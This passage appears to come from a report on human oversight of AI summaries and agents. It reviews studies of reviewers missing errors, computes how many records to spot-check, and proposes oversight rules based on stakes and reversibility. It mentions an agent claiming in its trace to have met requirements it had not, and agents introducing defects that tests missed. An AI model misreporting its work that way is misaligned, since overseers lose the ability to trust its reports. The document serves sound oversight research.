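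Showing the source beside the summary lets readers compare the two, but they may still miss errors. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed people hospital discharge instructions next to an accurate or inaccurate version by GPT-4o. In the second experiment, with 563 online workers and six errors per inaccurate text, people trusted the accurate version more, but by only 0.20 points on a five-point scale. Putting the altered passages in bold made no difference. People who relied more on AI in general distinguished less between accurate and inaccurate texts, and the regression results imply that the gap in trust disappears for someone about 0.44 points above average on the reliance scale.

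Everyone in the trial saw the source, so the trial can't show whether displaying it is better than hiding it. Two of the four trust questions were about AI tools in general, and one faulty text is unlikely to change people's trust in those much. The researchers didn't ask participants to find errors, and some may have noticed one and still given AI a good rating. The result is therefore weak evidence against displaying the source, but it is a good reason not to assume that readers will compare two texts just because both are on the screen.

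The physicians in the heart failure study had both references and the full record. They finished in 9.45 minutes on average with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). With only eight physicians, the study could have missed a real saving of a minute. Seven of the eight expected the summaries to save them time. With a summary, the physicians answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. The references were at the bottom of each summary, and one suggestion was to show them when the reader hovers over a claim.

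Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to design something better for checking agents. Their new interface put a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions beside its steps, with links between them. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's answers were right, using both the old interface and the new one:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
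| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught (worked out from the reported results) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people no longer rejecting correct answers. People caught wrong answers faster, but they caught no more of them and were more confident about those they missed. The estimates are rough with so few participants, and the confidence effect could be close to zero. The interface may have made people more confident by putting a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if it hadn't. In an earlier test of three designs, a flowchart of the agent's process did worst. People using it caught 39% of wrong answers, compared with 65% for those using a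 list of requirements. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable.

Experience with AI agents may not help reviewers catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. Participants with more Python skill caught a larger share of the defects, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, so the time a reviewer spends may be a better sign of a real check than their confidence.

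### How many records to read

Reading the raw record is the only safeguard on the list that doesn't depend on another model's choices. It is too slow to do every time, but a random sample can show how often an assistant omits decisive facts. If a share $q$ of summaries has such an omission, the chance that $n$ random checks include at least one of them is

$1 - (1-q)^n$.

With $q$ at 5%, 59 checks give a 95% chance, because $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048. With $q$ at 1%, it takes 299 checks.

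This assumes that the reader always spots the omission. If the reader spots it with probability $d$, the formula needs $qd$ in place of $q$. The 39% from the coding study is a rough guide to $d$, since finding a defect in code is a different task from finding an omission:

| Summaries that omit a decisive fact | Checks needed if readers spot every omission | Checks needed if they spot 39% |
|---|---|---|
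| 5% | 59 | 151 |
| 2% | 149 | 379 |
| 1% | 299 | 759 |

If readers spot 39% of omissions and 5% of summaries have one, 59 checks have only a 69% chance of finding any. Sampling could also make readers less alert, because most of the records they open will be fine. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. An organisation can measure how many omissions its own readers catch by adding a few summaries with known omissions to the sample, which may also keep the readers alert.

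If readers look up only two facts per summary, at the 145 seconds per fact measured in the earlier test of log viewers, checking 59 summaries takes nearly five hours and checking 299 takes about 24 hours. Looking up facts from a list is quicker than reading the whole record, but it will miss a decisive fact that nobody put on the list.

Random checks give the least protection when omissions cluster in rare, serious cases. Suppose 2% of summaries concern serious decisions and half of those omit a decisive fact, while no other summaries do. The overall omission rate is 1%, so 59 random checks have a 55% chance of finding nothing, even if readers spot every omission. The sample has a 30% chance of including no summaries about serious decisions. Reading five summaries about serious decisions would give a 97% chance of finding an omission.

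It is therefore better to sample serious decisions separately, and to read the record for every one if there are only a few. The sorting should depend on what the decision will do, not on how worrying the summary sounds, because the billing summary sounds routine.

Even a good sample measures only how often problems occur. It doesn't protect a particular decision, because a company that reads 59 of 1,000 records could still act on an error in one of the 941 it didn't read.

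### A rule based on stakes and reversibility

Reading the record before a decision is worth the cost $c$ if

$q \times d \times L > c$,

where $L$ is the loss that finding the omission would prevent. Suppose two hours of reading cost \$120. With $q$ at 5% and $d$ at 39%, the reading pays for itself if the loss is more than about \$6,100. If the decision is easy to undo, $L$ is only the cost of undoing it plus any harm done before someone notices. For a rare and serious decision, nobody will have a trustworthy figure for $q$, so the calculation is mainly useful for ordinary ones.

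*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends making oversight stricter as the impact of an action grows, asking for confirmation before irreversible steps, and preferring drafts, dry runs and staged execution where possible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that a second person could review consequential actions. Applied to summaries, this gives the following rule:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
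|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Use a summary with required fields, and sample the records | Also look up the one or two facts that would stop the decision |
| **High stakes** | Add a presence check, open the links behind the main claims, and commit in stages | Have two people check the record for every fact that would stop the decision |

For a routine status update like the weekly billing report, required fields and occasional sampling are enough because nothing happens as a direct result of it. The fields would probably bring up the 12 failing accounts and the 200 missing checks. The risk is that somebody later uses a series of reassuring updates to justify switching off the old system, a decision nobody considered when choosing how carefully to check the updates.

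When a team asks for more money for a project that is 18% over budget, the template should require the amount, the cause and whether costs are still rising, with a link to the accounts for each. The second provider could be asked for the case against paying, since the decision depends a lot on what the summary emphasizes. The principal can then approve one month's spending and decide on the rest later, which limits the loss if the summary was wrong.

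When a shutdown would be irreversible, the principal should first try to make it reversible, for example by keeping a readable copy of all the old balances. Before anyone switches the system off, two people should separately search the log for customers without a working account and for checks that didn't run. If each has a 39% chance of spotting a problem, and they don't tend to miss the same things, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. That is still too low for a decision like this, so the company should also run the balance check on all 1,200 accounts rather than rely on people reading the log.

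Software can help by making an agent wait for approval before any command it can't undo. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for such commands, about one for every five sessions, so the interruptions would be rare. But the pattern covered commands such as forced overwrites and bulk deletions, and it might miss a command that switches off a billing system because that could look ordinary. If the company can't finish the balance check before the licence ends in 30 days, paying to extend the licence is probably safer than switching off on time.
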